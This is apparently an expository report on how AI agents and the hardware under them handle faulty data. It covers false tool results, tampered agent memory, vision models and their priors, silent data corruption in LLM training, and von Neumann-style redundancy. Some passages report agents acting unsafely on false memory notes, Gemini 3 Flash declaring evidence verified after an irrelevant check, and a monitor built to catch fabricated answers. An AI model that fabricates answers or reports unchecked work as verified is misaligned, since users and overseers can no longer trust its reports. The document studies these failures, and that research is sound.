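In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. More repeats would have helped little, because the fault was permanent, like a switch stuck on "high". The researchers had provided another route to the data in every task, and using it could have exposed the problem.

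### False records in memory

A wrong tool result usually affects one task, but an agent may reuse a wrong note for months. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that keep notes about their working environment. A typical note might record that a code branch is unprotected and can be overwritten. If someone has since protected the branch, an agent that follows the note does damage.

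The researchers built 150 cases. The agent should act in 125 of them and stop in the other 25. They ran each case with one crucial record correct, false or missing, and kept everything else the same. The planner was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| The crucial record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| false | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

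Removing a false record prevented most of the harm but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent still lacked the fact it needed. The table also shows roughly when an agent would do better without its notes. If a share p of the notes is false, keeping them gives a success rate of 80.7 − 42p per cent, which is better than the 45.3% without them unless more than about 84% are false. The threshold for unsafe actions is much lower, since keeping the notes makes these actions more frequent once about 22% of the notes are false. So a designer can't choose a single level of trust in memory without deciding how much worse an unsafe action is than an unfinished task.

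The kind of error matters too. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation. Each night the model rewrote its notes from the day's transcript, and after the tenth night it answered questions from the notes alone. The experiment tested a theory that dreams help the brain generalise by distorting its memories, so Zou altered some of the messages before each rewrite. In some runs he inserted passages and words from *Moby-Dick*, and in others he replaced details with plausible but wrong ones, such as "peaches" with "cherries".

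The agent answered 76% of the questions correctly both with a clean transcript and when 40% of the messages were corrupted with text from *Moby-Dick*. Its score fell to 60% when the same share contained wrong details. In one run with the *Moby-Dick* text, Zou found 112 notes in the agent's memory that marked material as corrupted, and nothing from the novel. Nobody had warned the model that the transcript might be damaged. In one run with wrong details, Zou found only one such note.

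Zou also looked at questions whose answers appeared in several messages, at least one of which was intact. When the damaged copies contained random text, the agent answered 79% of these questions correctly. When they contained plausible wrong details, it answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% from a clean transcript. A drop to about half the normal rate is roughly what one would expect if the agent couldn't tell which copy was right, though the number of copies varied between questions. The gap is large, although the results come from one model and three conversation histories.

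A passage about whaling in a conversation about fruit is far more probable if something has corrupted the transcript than if nothing has. The message "Cherries" is about equally probable either way, so on its own it gives the agent almost no reason to suspect a fault.

### Overriding a correct observation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate observation because it is surprising. This can be rational. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a strawberry being blue, and its image encoding is 100 times as probable if the strawberry is blue as if it is red. The encoding raises the odds of blue from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%, so "red" is still the better answer. If half the strawberries in its pictures were blue, the same encoding would justify 99% confidence in blue. A model that learned from ordinary photographs may therefore be wrong about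 altered ones even if it combines image and expectation correctly.

Background knowledge also protects against false records. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 36 real facts, using another real capital city as the false value. When every retrieved record was false, the agents copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. The same resistance would also make agents more likely to reject a true record of a surprising change, such as a country moving its capital.

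*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, on pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colours. When asked what colour "this" object was, every model named the colour shown more than 80% of the time, so each gave the object's usual colour instead in fewer than one case in five.

The models made their more striking errors when asked about the colour of "most" objects of that kind. They answered well when the picture showed the usual colour, but their accuracy fell sharply when it didn't, and they often gave the colour in the picture. They had identified that colour correctly, then generalised from one odd strawberry to strawberries in general. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar effect when a picture of a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat led a model to predict "rainbow" instead of "black". The unrealistically coloured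 parts of the image contributed most to the answer.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a related dataset of 469 recoloured pictures to study how models switch between the image and their memory. It analysed only the pictures for which a model had answered both types of question correctly, so its results don't measure how often models fail. Colour is also among the easiest things to see in a picture, and expectations could have more influence when the detail is small or the image is blurred, because the likelihood ratio from the encoding is then closer to 1.

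An agent that distrusted every surprising input would accept fewer false readings but reject more true ones. To reduce both errors, it needs better evidence about which inputs are wrong.

### What lets an agent notice a fault

The most useful evidence is usually a second record of the same fact. Zhu and colleagues showed this by tampering with an agent's memory. Their agent records its plan and the facts it has verified, and it can clear its context when the context gets too long. After a reset, it has only its instructions, the question and its memory. The researchers took runs that had succeeded without tampering and altered the memory at different times.

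When Zhu and colleagues changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end. When they changed a verified fact several steps after the agent had recorded it, the agent often noticed, because the search results that had established the fact were still in its context. When they changed a fact recorded before a reset, the agent never recovered. The paper gives no rates for these outcomes.

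The paper describes the error after a reset as undetectable in principle. An agent that relies on its context could not detect it, but this agent could have searched the web again. For future work, the paper suggests storing each fact with a pointer to its source so that the agent can look it up later. The same kind of record, a log of readings with their sources and times, helped the core system undo a faulty reading.

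An agent also needs a way to decide when to check its information. In one comparison by Peng and colleagues, the agent received an explicit prompt to inspect the current workspace and update its information. It did so in 105 of 150 cases, and its success rate with a false record was only 42.0%. Their own system, StateWise, checks records more selectively. Before an action with lasting effects, it removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, the record matters, so StateWise checks it against the workspace or with the developer, corrects it, and has the agent make a new plan.

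On the 150 main cases, this raised the success rate of agents with a false record from 38.7% to 93.3%, with no unsafe actions. Agents with a correct record and no extra checks reached only 80.7%, so part of the gain must come from something other than repairing the record. The test also favoured the method, because each case had one faulty record, a simulated developer answered the questions, and the designers had supplied the means of checking each fact.

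A second source helps only if it checks the point in doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which the locations in a set of evidence were implausible. The model Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only the times, received a positive result and reported that everything was in order. That result was equally likely whether the locations were true or false, so it should have left the doubt about them unchanged.

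Using another model to judge an answer can fail for the same reason. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that used a stronger model to judge whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, because the monitor had no independent way to check the facts. They replaced most of these judgements with ordinary code that checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output and, where the task calls for a total or an average, recalculates it from the retrieved rows. The full monitor, which also checks for errors during the task, reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

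The final check is good at catching invented values, but it would accept the revenue figure of $32,000 because the rows the agent received add up to that. To detect that half the table was missing, the monitor would need information that the truncation hadn't affected, such as a separate count of the rows in the database.

Comparing records also assumes that the computer processes them correctly. An arithmetic error in computing next-token probabilities from the context can change what the agent writes, even if every record it started from is intact.

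## How often AI hardware computes a wrong result

How much protection a core system needs against its own faults depends on how often the hardware computes a wrong result and how much harm those errors do. Most of the published evidence comes from companies that train language models. They run tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so a fault that might not occur on one computer in a century appears within days.

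### Kinds of fault

A transient fault happens once and leaves the hardware undamaged, as when a particle of radiation flips a stored bit. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, such as a point in a circuit that stays at 0 whatever the input. An intermittent fault also comes from a lasting defect but produces errors only under certain conditions. For example, a worn transistor that switches slightly too slowly may cause errors only at a particular voltage or clock speed.

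Some electrical defects in chips escape the manufacturer's tests, and others develop with use. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on a tool for finding these defects, distinguishes them from logic bugs, which are mistakes in a processor's design and so affect every chip with that design. An electrical defect affects one chip or a few, and often only one of a chip's cores.

Compilers and numerical software can also produce wrong results on working hardware, and replacing the chip doesn't fix those errors. Attackers can flip bits deliberately, and ordinary failure rates can't be used to estimate that risk.

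Large computers protect their memory with error-correcting codes. When the computer stores a value, it also stores a few check bits calculated from it, which it uses to check for changes when it reads the value back. The usual codes correct one flipped bit and detect two. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion hours for one kind of unprotected memory, or about one every 2.3 years. A code makes such failures about a thousand times rarer.

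But the code protects a value only from when it is written to memory until it is read. If the processor gets a multiplication wrong, the memory hardware calculates check bits for the wrong product, so the later check passes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that codes can also miss errors on unprotected paths between components and errors of three or more bits in memory.

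### What one flipped bit does

A computer stores most fractions in the form

± 1.m × 2^(e − 127),

with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent e and the rest for the mantissa m. The 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has seven. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a 32-bit number by at most about one part in 8 million and a bfloat16 number by less than 1%. Even the highest mantissa bit changes a number by no more than half.

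Exponent bits matter far more. Bit j, counting from 0 at the low end, contributes 2^j to the exponent, so flipping it multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1.

| Exponent bit flipped | Factor | 0.1 becomes about | 3 becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.025 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 48 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0004 | 768 |
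| 4 | 65,536 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 0 |

If 0.1 is a probability, a check for values above 1 would catch only two of the eight flips. A neural network mostly adds up long lists of products, so it matters more whether a flip makes a value larger or smaller. If one term among thousands shrinks to almost nothing, the sum changes little, but a term that grows to 10¹⁹ overwhelms all the others.

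A floating-point number whose exponent bits are all 1 stands for infinity or "not a number" (NaN). Only the highest exponent bit of the number 1 is 0, so flipping that bit turns 1 into infinity. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN can spread through a whole calculation.

### Fault rates in data centres

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. Dixit and colleagues describe a case in which files were disappearing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the result was 0. The engineers traced the problem to one core of one processor, which computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². It repeated the wrong answer on every attempt, and the machine's logs showed no errors.

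Facebook's tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors, very roughly one machine in a thousand. Earlier research had focused on radiation and treated these errors as about one-in-a-million events. Dixit and colleagues found rates orders of magnitude higher, and the failures they saw were repeatable. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists Google and Alibaba among the other companies that have observed such errors at scale.

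The figures for AI come mainly from training, which adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of them, in many small steps. At each step, a forward pass computes the model's predictions for a batch of text and a "loss", which measures how wrong they are. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each parameter, and the program uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.

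Google's engineers expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), their report on the first Gemini models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days.

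A newer log from Meta records more interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 37 in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of all interruptions in that job. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

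The paper doesn't give the length of the log, but it reports an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the log's 678 interruptions would span about 74 days. There would then be a numerical interruption every two days and a newly discovered bad machine every ten or eleven days, so new bad machines would be found about as often as events occurred in the older estimates.

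Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run in which the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. Together, these figures imply that about 0.015% of steps were corrupted, or one in 6,700. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would include about 15 corrupted ones.

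All these counts leave out errors that nobody noticed. The Gemini system repeated a step only if its measurements looked wrong, and the Meta logs include only problems that interrupted the job.

### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured errors on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. The researchers trained the same model on each defective machine and on a healthy one, using the same data and a compiler that fixed the order of every instruction. Healthy machines produce identical numbers under these conditions, so any difference came from the defect.

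The researchers first compared the output of each block within the model's layers, then overwrote the defective machine's values with the correct ones to stop errors from accumulating. Three of the machines made no errors in this test. On the worst of the other 12, 2.9% of the values from one type of block were wrong in the forward pass. On the least affected, fewer than one value in 100 trillion was wrong. The errors came in bursts, and on one machine the wrong values in a block were at times off by an average of more than 100 times their correct size.

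In the next experiment, the researchers let errors build up within a training step but restored the correct parameters after it. The resulting error in the gradient was small, at most 5.1% of the gradient's overall size.

Ma and colleagues then let errors accumulate from step to step. The loss curves on all 15 machines looked the same as on a healthy one, but the parameters drifted away from the correct values. The drift was similarly fast on most machines, even though their error rates differed enormously. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. They conclude that an error pushes training onto a slightly different path, and the training process itself then widens the gap.

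Hardware errors can change the course of training without making the resulting model worse. The researchers also trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of maths problems, the models from most of the defective machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on 35 to 42% of the answers. But training on a healthy machine with the data in a different order changed 57% of the answers, and accuracy was similar in all these cases.

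The exception was a machine on which the loss shot up near the end of training on a reading-comprehension set. The resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model trained on the healthy machine. On two other machines, the loss shot up early enough for training to recover.

This study is the best evidence of what a bad machine does to training, because the defects were real. It can't show how common such machines are, since the researchers chose machines that had failed a test. Each model also trained entirely on one defective machine, while a large run would have such a machine among thousands of others. The measurements probably reduced the number of errors, because constantly comparing results left the chips less busy. One machine that rarely made errors in the first experiment produced a wrong gradient at every step in the second.

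### Injecting errors into matrix multiplication

Unlike Ma and colleagues, Altenbernd and colleagues could choose which errors occurred, because they created them on a GPU that worked correctly. Their program flipped a chosen bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored it afterwards, so that only that calculation was wrong. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in language-model training.

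The first experiments used a model of 60 million parameters, trained for 1,000 steps in bfloat16. Flipping a mantissa or sign bit had no noticeable effect. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4 (numbered as in the table above) raised the final loss, and flipping bit 5, 6 or 7 produced NaNs.

Errors in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief spike but rarely a lasting one. Errors in the backward pass entered the gradient directly and raised its overall size, normally about 2, to as much as 10¹⁹.

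Training programs usually limit such jumps by "clipping", which multiplies the whole gradient by τ/G if its size G exceeds a threshold τ. Clipping prevented most of the severe damage, but when G is infinite, the factor is 0 and the program discards everything it learned from that step. In a large run, one faulty chip could therefore waste a step's work on thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues didn't test this because they used a single GPU.

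The loss depended heavily on how often errors occurred. It was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with errors at every step, 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with errors in one out of a hundred. With errors in one step out of a thousand, the average loss was 4.30, the same as without faults.

In longer training runs of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, each injected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. When the researchers had the program repeat any step that changed the parameters abnormally, the loss returned to its fault-free value. However, they switched the fault off during the repeated step, whereas Facebook's faulty core would have given the same wrong answer again. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a related protection method.

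Altenbernd and colleagues describe their error rates as stress tests, well above what companies report. They also injected errors only into matrix multiplication, while real defects may do most of their damage elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that checksums on matrix multiplication did not reliably catch errors on their defective machines, which Altenbernd and colleagues take as a sign that the faults lay in other parts of the chips. If so, the experiment is still a good guide to which bits matter, but it is less informative about how a typical defective machine behaves.

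### Permanent defects

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, tried to study realistic defects in a controlled experiment. Several of them work at NVIDIA, and they simulated the circuits of its H100 GPU from the actual design. They fixed individual points in the circuits at 0 or 1, fed in calculations from real training and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 16 GPUs and made one GPU reproduce the patterns that the chip's own checks would miss. To simulate an intermittent defect, they introduced errors in only a fraction of the training steps.

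They completed 7,664 runs in three number formats and measured each final model by its perplexity, a score for predicting text in which lower is better. Fault-free runs scored about 28.54 and varied by up to 1%, so the researchers counted anything within 1% as unchanged. The results for the smaller model, with 124 million parameters, were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
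|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits in total) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never produced a model with unnoticed damage. This may be better for developers, because they can easily see a crash and restart the job.

Some faults caused brief spikes in the loss before training recovered. More frequent faults could make the program skip so many steps that it stopped learning. Other runs finished with a higher loss but no NaN or other warning. In some runs, the loss looked normal throughout while the parameters drifted. Tyagi and colleagues gave the larger models two language tests and found that accuracy had fallen even in runs that had recovered or kept a normal loss.

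A defect that acted in at most 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. In FP16, a defect that acted at every step left median perplexity almost unchanged, at 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of 192 or more. Defects that began earlier in training did more harm.

The LLM-PRISM results partly conflict with those of Altenbernd and colleagues, who found the backward pass much more sensitive than the forward pass. In LLM-PRISM, errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful, and errors in the parameter gradients did little damage. One reason is that a group of GPUs averages these gradients before using them, which divides one GPU's error by 16. That makes a small error negligible, but an error of 10¹⁹ would still overwhelm the average.

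The share of unchanged runs depends on how often the researchers made each defect act, so it isn't the probability that a real defect is harmless. The researchers also assumed only one defect at a time and used models with at most 355 million parameters. The study better supports the conclusion that a normal loss curve is poor evidence of sound hardware, which Ma and colleagues also found on real machines.

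### Wrong answers from sound hardware

Deployed models can also give wrong outputs when every chip works. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why many users of its Claude models received worse answers in August and early September 2025. One cause was a routing mistake that sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. This mistake didn't require any arithmetic error, but the other two problems affected how the system calculated or chose tokens.

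A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the middle of the reply.

The other problem was in the step that picks a token. Anthropic's models computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some later operations in 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the system sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code, because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug, which made a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens occasionally return completely wrong results.

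The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company began investigating after users complained. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but didn't say how many tokens it changed. Each wrong token would have entered the model's context, which the model takes as given.

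### How far the core is from certainty

The Llama 3 log covers the equivalent of about 2,400 years of work by a single GPU and lists six interruptions from silent corruption, or one every 400 years. If each GPU performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is one noticed event in 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if the true error rate were a billion times higher, treating the result of a single operation as certain would be almost harmless.

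The same assumption is almost certainly false for a whole training run. If events are independent and average six in 54 days, the chance that a 54-day run has none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. A core system that ran on eight GPUs for a year would be in between, with about a 2% chance of a noticed event.

Errors are spread very unevenly across chips, which these averages don't show. Most chips may never make a silent error, while the worst machine that Ma and colleagues tested got almost 3% of some values wrong, and Facebook's faulty core got certain calculations wrong every time. The main uncertainty for a core system is therefore whether it is running on a defective chip. A designer who assumed that every operation had a tiny, independent chance of error would repeat the mistake of the filter that treated each reading from a stuck switch as new evidence.

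## Redundant computation, voting and shared failures

The duplicate hardware that the dogmatist recommends for faults inside the core system works very well when the copies fail independently. In practice, its reliability also depends on the component that compares the copies' outputs and on how often a single cause makes several copies fail at once.

### Codes, copies and checksums

Protecting data takes the least overhead when a machine only stores or transmits it. A parity bit is an extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The bits 1011 contain three 1s, so their parity bit is 1. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd and the check detects the error, though it doesn't show which bit flipped. If two bits flip, the total stays even and the check misses the error.

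Several overlapping parity checks can locate an error. Suppose four data bits have three parity bits. The first covers data bits 1, 2 and 3, the second covers 1, 2 and 4, and the third covers 1, 3 and 4. If data bit 2 flips, the first two checks fail and the third passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the hardware can flip bit 2 back. But if bits 2 and 3 both flip, only the second and third checks fail, which looks like a flip in bit 4. One more parity bit, covering all the others, reveals the double error because its check fails after one flip but passes after two. Computer memory commonly uses a larger code of this type, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

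These codes don't protect calculations, but a system can check a calculation by doing it twice and comparing the results. If each copy is wrong with probability p and the copies fail independently, both are wrong with probability p². The comparison misses an error only when both copies are wrong in the same way, so for p = 0.001 the chance of a missed error is at most one in a million.

A disagreement between two copies doesn't show which is right, so the machine has to repeat the calculation or stop. Stopping is fine if the system has a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Repeating the calculation helps with a transient fault, but not with a permanent one like the fault in Facebook's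 defective core.

With three copies, the machine can take a majority vote and carry on. Suppose that the result is a single bit. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each of three copies independently gives a wrong bit with probability p = 0.001, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for a single copy. Voting increases the chance of error only if p is above one half. When the result is a long number rather than a bit, two faulty copies will usually give different wrong answers, so there is no majority and the machine can at least detect the problem.

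Matrix multiplication can be checked with much less computation, using a method Huang and Abraham published in 1984. For example, if matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The columns of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying that row by B gives (62, 72), the column sums of the product. If the chip had computed 54 instead of 50, the second column would have added up to 76 instead of 72. In a similar check on the rows, the second row would have added up to 97 instead of 93. Together, the two checks show that the entry in the second row and column is too large by 4.

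Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the two checksum checks add about 2n². For n = 1,000, that is only 0.2% more arithmetic, although moving the data adds further overhead. The checksums protect only the matrix multiplication.

### The voter and the shared fault

The figure of 3 in a million assumes that the voter never fails. If it outputs the wrong bit with probability v, the total error is

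v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³).

It also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of each copy's faults come from a cause that affects all the copies, such as a shared power supply or a design mistake. Engineers call these common-cause failures. With p = 0.001, all the copies would be wrong at once in 10 of every million calculations.

| Arrangement, with p = 0.001 | Wrong results per million |
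|---|---|
| One copy | 1,000 |
| Three copies, perfect voter, independent faults | 3 |
| Three copies, voter wrong once in 10,000 | 103 |
| Three copies, perfect voter, 1% of faults shared | 13 |
| Five copies, perfect voter, 1% of faults shared | 10 |

Even a voter ten times as reliable as the copies causes nearly all the remaining errors. If the voter is perfect but 1% of faults are shared, the shared faults cause more than three times as many errors as the independent ones. Adding two more copies removes almost all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, just as more messages from a stuck pressure switch add no evidence about the tank. A designer therefore gains more from using a simple, well-tested voter and separating the copies than from adding copies.

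### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied what a machine can achieve if every part, including the voters, is unreliable. He presented his results in lectures in 1952 and published them in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He assumed that each component gives the opposite of its correct output with a fixed probability ε, independently of everything else in the machine. He noted that it would be much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he analysed the simpler case.

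His first example is a memory loop that keeps passing one bit back to itself. If it flips the bit with probability ε in each cycle, the probability that the bit is still correct after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

If a memory element flips its stored bit with probability ε = 0.001 in each cycle, the probability that the bit is still correct falls to about 0.57 after 1,000 cycles. Von Neumann's main worry was that the content becomes irrelevant, because the bit loses its information about the input as this probability approaches one half.

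Voting can stop this decay, but only down to a limit. The output of any circuit comes from some last component. If everything before that component makes its intended output wrong with probability q, the actual output is wrong with probability

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If the final component in a circuit independently flips its output bit with probability ε, and ε is no more than one half, that bit is wrong with probability at least ε. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, state this limit for any circuit of noisy gates, the elementary components that turn a few input bits into one output bit. Redundancy earlier in the circuit therefore cannot make a single output bit more reliable than the gate that produces it.

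Jeffrey's doubt that any datum is certain can be stated exactly for a machine built from unreliable gates. If the last gate fails with probability ε, the final bit is correct with probability at most 1 − ε, and no arrangement of similar gates can raise this to 1. A core system can still be certain which bit it received, which is all the boundary claim requires, even if it can't be certain that the bit is correct. In real hardware, ε is very small.

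Von Neumann also found how much noise a majority vote can tolerate. If three independent inputs are each wrong with probability η, a noisy majority gate is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Repeated voting brings the error down to the value at which input and output are equally unreliable:

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

This is 0.0103 for ε = 0.01, barely above the last-gate limit, and about 0.15 for ε = 0.1. It reaches one half at ε = 1/6, and from that value up, the vote's output is less reliable than its inputs.

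To get the error below ε, von Neumann carried each message on a bundle of N lines instead of representing it by a single bit. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its lines are on, "no" if at most a fraction Δ are on, and undecided otherwise. For example, if Δ is 0.1 and a bundle has 100 lines that each err independently with probability 0.01, the chance that more than ten are wrong is about 6 in a billion. Von Neumann showed how to build a whole machine from such bundles and make its error as small as desired without improving the components. The last-gate limit applies again whenever a single noisy component has to turn the bundle into one bit.

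A computation has to combine bits as well as preserve them, and each combination adds errors. Von Neumann's design therefore alternates layers that compute with layers that vote. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes separate limits for preserving bits (the "denoising threshold") and computing with them (the "computation threshold"), and extends the construction to signals with more than two values. According to Evans and Schulman, von Neumann's method worked when the gate error probability ε was below 0.0073, far below 1/6.

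Later work closed the gap for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that formulas of three-input gates can compute reliably if ε is below 1/6 and can't otherwise. Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs, for which the exact threshold is

βₖ = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 1/6 for three inputs and about 23% for five. Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the threshold for two-input gates is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, and conjectured that it also holds for circuits that reuse intermediate results.

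In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the probability of error stays below some fixed value under one half, however large the computation. The theorems also assume that every gate fails with exactly the same probability, which Unger (2010) calls unrealistic in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*. As the title indicates, a mixture that includes better gates can be harder to compute with. A design may depend on knowing the noise level precisely, as well as on the noise being low.

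Reliability also takes extra gates. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that a function of sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s gates if each fails independently with a fixed probability. Sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes the parity of n bits, so parity has s = n. Perfect two-input gates can compute parity with n − 1 gates, so noise multiplies the number needed by a factor that grows like log n. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had stated this theorem in 1977, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found errors in the proof.

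The theory mostly supports the dogmatist's position. In principle, reliable computation is possible even with far more noise than any working chip has, and the logarithmic overhead stays small even for very large computations. But all of these results assume that faults are independent.

### When sound copies disagree

Comparing copies is difficult because two healthy machines often produce different results when they calculate with floating-point numbers. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, the bfloat16 format can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their partial results can vary from run to run.

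*TrainSDC* measures this effect in training. The researchers repeatedly trained a 135-million-parameter model without injecting faults. The final loss differed between runs by up to 0.0005, and at individual steps the difference reached 0.009. They therefore treated the effect of an injected fault as real only if it exceeded the largest difference between fault-free runs.

A designer can remove the variation by fixing the order of every operation, as Ma and colleagues did to compare defective machines with a healthy one. Otherwise, the system must count copies as disagreeing only when their results differ by more than some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Many of the missed errors are harmless, like a flip in the lowest bits of a number, but a small difference can change a decision when two options are nearly tied.

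Even the choice of tolerance can introduce a fault. In an earlier study, programs that did equivalent calculations in different orders had seemed to fail because of rounding, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. Four of the programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact arithmetic, but the cosine of 0.1° is 0.9999985, so a comparison to five decimal places treats it as an angle of zero. These programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

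### Selective checking in TrainSDC

Training a language model already takes a lot of computation, and doing every calculation twice would double it. *TrainSDC* investigates which parts of training need an exact check and which need only monitoring.

Its main finding concerns attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values.

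The researchers trained two small models and corrupted the output of one component at a time, altering 100,000 numbers in 1% of the steps. Faults in values and most other components caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, which then faded. Faults in queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest differences at the end of training. When a query is wrong, the attention weights still add up to 1, so the model averages correct values in the wrong proportions. The result has a normal size, so no later check on size will detect the fault, but the model still learns from attending to the wrong tokens.

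TrainSDC therefore computes all the queries and keys twice from the same inputs. To avoid storing both sets, it reduces each set to a pair of 64-bit fingerprints and compares those bit for bit. One fingerprint in each pair also depends on the position of each number, so that two changes are less likely to cancel out. An exact comparison is possible because the same chip repeats the same operations.

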